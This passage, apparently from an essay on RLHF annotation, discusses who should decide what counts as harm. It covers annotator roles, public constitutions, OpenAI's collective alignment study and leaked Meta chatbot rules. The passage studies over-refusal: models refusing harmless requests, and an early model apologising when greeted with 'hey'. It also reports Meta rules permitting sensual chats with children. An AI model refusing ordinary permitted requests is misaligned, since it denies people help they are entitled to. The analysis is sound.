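A suitable experiment would start with three kinds of request: plainly dangerous, plainly harmless, and contested ones like the paracetamol question. For each request, annotators would compare a refusal, a careful answer and a full answer. Ten people would judge every pair, and some would judge it again two weeks later so that the researchers could set aside unstable choices. The researchers would then build several training sets from the same votes:

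- the majority label, repeated ten times for each pair;
- all ten labels;
- all ten labels except minority votes for answering;
- all ten labels except minority votes for refusing.

In the last two sets, the researchers would repeat some of the remaining labels so that each pair had ten labels again. All the sets would then be the same size, unlike those in the comparison of toxicity ratings. Comparing the second set with the third would isolate the effect of permissive dissent, and comparing it with the fourth would isolate the effect of cautious dissent.

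The researchers would train the same starting model on each set several times, and repeat the whole procedure with a new sample of annotators to check that the result doesn't depend on who took part. They would also need to vary β. At 0.1, a 60/40 vote and a unanimous one both lead to almost constant refusal, so a difference between the training sets might appear only at higher values.

Three measurements would matter: how often each model answers dangerous requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how people from both sides of the original votes rate its responses to contested requests without knowing which model wrote them. If the model trained with permissive votes gave more dangerous answers, the worry about those votes would be justified. If it gave no more dangerous answers and refused fewer harmless requests, removing the votes would have made the chatbot less useful without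 making it safer.

The labels would be inexpensive. A thousand pairs with ten votes each would cost about $5,000, excluding any retests, at the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total.

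## Who should have the last word on what counts as harm

Suppose someone runs this experiment and finds that keeping the votes for answering makes a chatbot refuse 50 fewer harmless requests in every thousand, but answer one additional dangerous request. People could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the trade-off is worth it. Annotators, developers and the public each have some claim to make that decision.

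*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what annotators' judgements are for, and describes three possible roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, as members of a group that represents the public.

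The roles differ most when the designers disagree with the annotators. Suppose four of the five annotators reject response B, the careful answer about paracetamol, but the designers think it is the right answer. If the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the four are mistaken and the designers can overrule them. If the annotators provide evidence, their votes give the designers a reason to doubt their own opinion, though better evidence could outweigh the votes. If the annotators have authority, the vote is binding, and the designers should train the model to refuse even if they still think refusing is wrong.

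### What each role requires

The table applies Coyne's advice to response B.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who answer test items as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels and with one another | Majority vote |
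| Evidence about a fact | Pharmacists or doctors | Given what you know, is the stated limit correct? | See whether the experts agree | Majority vote |
| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people object to this answer? | Don't expect agreement with the designers or with one another | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to give this answer? | Don't expect agreement with the designers or with one another | Whatever method is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

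On a factual question, hiring more annotators helps only if they know something about the subject. If five pharmacists each have a 90% chance of being right about a drug's dose limit, and their mistakes are independent, their majority has a 99% chance of being right. With five people who vaguely remember a leaflet and each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority's chance falls to 32%.

Collecting evidence about community opinion is a form of descriptive annotation, so low agreement among annotators is not a flaw. Using annotators to extend the designers' judgement is close to prescriptive annotation.

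Five workers from a labelling company have no authority over anyone. Coyne thinks a group can gain authority if its members are selected randomly or to represent the population, and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, partly because people who lose one vote may win the next, but that reason is weaker for a minority that loses every vote about its own safety.

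A developer can't give annotators authority over what counts as harm while also having them apply its own judgement, because screening out people who disagree with the company removes the independence that authority requires. It can more easily treat annotators' judgements as both evidence of what is harmful and authoritative decisions. People accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors are likely to find the truth and because they were chosen at random.

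Coyne reads the InstructGPT project as a case of extension, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as evidence, and jury learning as authority. Other cases, such as DeepMind's Sparrow, are harder to classify. Coyne counts Sparrow as evidence because annotators reported whether a reply had broken a rule. But DeepMind wrote the rules, so one could equally say that the annotators were extending its judgement.

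Unclear roles may also explain some of the low agreement between annotators. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's annotators could have taken "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by community standards or in their own opinion. This explanation is plausible, but Coyne reports no experiment that tests it by giving annotators the same responses but different roles.

### Dividing harm into separate questions

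Coyne recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, such as whether a drug dose is right. A sample of the community would judge offensiveness. The company would decide on tone, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks to customers. A representative group would decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, such as who won the 2020 US election. That question has a factual answer, but Coyne thinks the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input.

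This works for parts of response B. Pharmacists can check the limit, and the company can decide whether the reply should sound warm or clinical. But the main dispute is whether to state the limit at all, and there the dimensions can't be separated, because the number that helps someone look after a feverish relative could also help someone plan an overdose. Pharmacists might estimate how often each happens, but their training doesn't prepare them to decide how many people with headaches have to benefit to justify one poisoning.

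Suppose separate groups score each response for usefulness and danger, from 0 to 1. The careful answer gets 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for danger, and the refusal gets 0.1 and 0. The developer then trains the model on

usefulness − λ × danger

The answer's total is 0.9 − 0.3λ and the refusal's is 0.1, so the answer scores higher if λ is below about 2.67. Even if everyone agreed on all four scores, whoever chose λ would still decide whether the chatbot answers. Dai and colleagues' adjustable weight doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to set the limit on harm.

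Separate scores can also miss how the parts of a response depend on one another. Advice to seek emergency care after exceeding the limit is much more useful if the reply states the limit. A group that rated the advice without seeing the stated limit would undervalue it.

Coyne acknowledges that the proposal doesn't settle conflicts between values, but replies that any method that produces a single reward has to weigh values somehow, and that developers can ask which of the three roles should govern the weighing. That is fair, but it makes the choice of λ more important than all the careful choices about the other dimensions. By Coyne's own criteria, λ isn't a question of evidence, because reasonable people persistently disagree about it and no independent standard settles it. The remaining options are to let the company or a representative group decide.

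### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Members of the public could also help write the rules a model applies, instead of judging individual responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with 1,002 adults in the United States. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which produced the principles that Buyl and colleagues later borrowed.

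The sample was meant to represent US adults by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not include race because the survey company's tools did not support it. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in a pilot had been confused and submitted irrelevant statements. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not implement, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

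Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement then received a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, a threshold they chose so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A statement with 95% support in group A and 60% in group B scores 0.57 and fails, even if group A is twice as large as group B, so that 83% of all participants support it.

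Excluding statements on which the groups disagree stops a large group from imposing its rules on a small one, but it also leaves out the questions that most need somebody to decide them. For example, the constitution includes neither a statement that put the common good above individual rights nor one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues left the model to weigh the remaining principles where they conflict.

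About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a good response should do than what a bad one does. Participants gave the statement "AI should not give advice" too little support for it to be included, so the constitution has no general ban on advice that would rule out response B.

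The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant, whereas Anthropic's 2023 announcement had reported no significant difference.

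The models also seemed to refuse different questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public version more often declined to give opinions in political surveys, so its answers were slightly less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. That makes sense if the members of the public who supplied its rules wanted it to be impartial. The researchers wrote the moon landing question as part of a set meant to bring out differences between the models, and they did not count how often each model refused harmless requests.

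How cautious the models were also depended on how much weight the training data gave to harmlessness, which no participant voted on. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes early versions of both models that could respond to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The data gave harmlessness too much weight, and the researchers reduced it after people had evaluated the models. Setting this weight is the same kind of decision as choosing λ. If only the developer's staff make that decision, the public has little say in how often the model refuses, even if the public writes every principle.

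### Public opinion on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the company used people's judgements of responses to revise its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each one and explained the ranking.

A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly reflects how this model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

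Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals or report how the changes affected a trained model.

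In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company may propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final version. Coyne warns against "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its decisions as those of experts or the public while keeping control. Accusing OpenAI of this would be unfair, because it described its internal review openly. But agreement with 80% of the public's rankings doesn't make the public responsible for the rules.

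A written rule doesn't remove the problem of combining people's judgements, either. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants in the OpenAI study had rated or written for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The full data set keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

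When predicting which of two new responses a person would prefer, both versions were right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues also caution that a higher-scoring response is not always better, because the participants' criteria may conflict with principles such as safety.

### Rules that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders can't object to a rule if they don't know it exists. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters investigation from August 2025, describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

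The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of protected characteristics, and they accepted a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than White people. A chatbot could also invent a story that a living person had a disease, as long as it said the story was untrue.

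The standards prohibited definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend". Response B gives information when it states the limit on the packet, but it also tells anyone who has exceeded that limit to seek emergency care. An annotator would have to decide whether that instruction counts as definitive advice.

The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when "building and training" Meta's products. Reuters did not report which training labels came from it or how much it changed any model. The document warned that acceptable responses were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, so an annotator could accept a response under these standards and still choose a different one in a comparison.

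Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the revised document. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that the company later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers.

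The passages are hard to dismiss as a slip because so many departments had approved the document in Meta's internal review. Meta removed them within weeks in response to journalists' questions. This is only one case, but it supports the argument that people can correct written rules more easily than unwritten habits, if someone outside the company can read the rules.

Willison (2025) calls documents like this some of the best available evidence of how chatbots can be expected to behave, and asks AI companies for more openness. Companies have a reason to keep some details private, since a list of the disguised requests a model should catch would help people invent new disguises, but that reason doesn't apply to a rule about romantic conversations with children. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but says it doesn't cover every distinction in its internal policies, so readers can't assume that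 annotators work from the same text.

### Who answers for a bad rule

Developers can reply that they should have the last word because they are responsible for the product. If a chatbot's answer contributes to a poisoning, the victim's family may sue the company, but they can't sue a thousand survey participants. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the goals of the Model Spec. Coyne also sees an advantage in leaving responsibility with developers, because if annotators and the public share it, there may be nobody to answer for the harm.

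The law is less settled than this argument suggests. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the legal questions about content a chatbot produces remain open. She sees a clear moral difference between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and a company whose product writes it.

Even if developers are fully liable, they don't have to write all the rules. Carmakers are liable for defects in their cars, but governments set many of the safety standards the cars must meet. Liability is a good reason to let a company refuse a rule that would break the law or put people in serious danger. It is a weaker reason to let the company decide every contested question, and it doesn't justify keeping the decisions secret.

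Public panels can also choose harmful rules. The participants who wanted more tailored political content were judging responses one at a time, and OpenAI points out that the study did not ask them to consider the effects of someone producing such messages on a huge scale. A more representative panel doesn't solve this problem. If a clear majority of the population supports a rule that harms the rest, a large random panel will almost always endorse it.

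Expert advice and more time to deliberate might help if people haven't thought about the consequences, but not if the majority understands the harm and accepts it. Coyne therefore thinks annotators' authority should have limits, and their view of harm must at least be reasonable. Somebody has to set those limits, and Meta's standards show that a company's own experts can get them badly wrong.

One way to divide the power is to let a representative group settle contested cases within published limits, and to require the company to publicly explain whenever it overrules the group. If the group voted for the chatbot to answer a question and the company still wanted it to refuse, the company would have to name the law or the danger that justified refusing. Pharmacists, lawyers and people who had needed the answer could then dispute the explanation.
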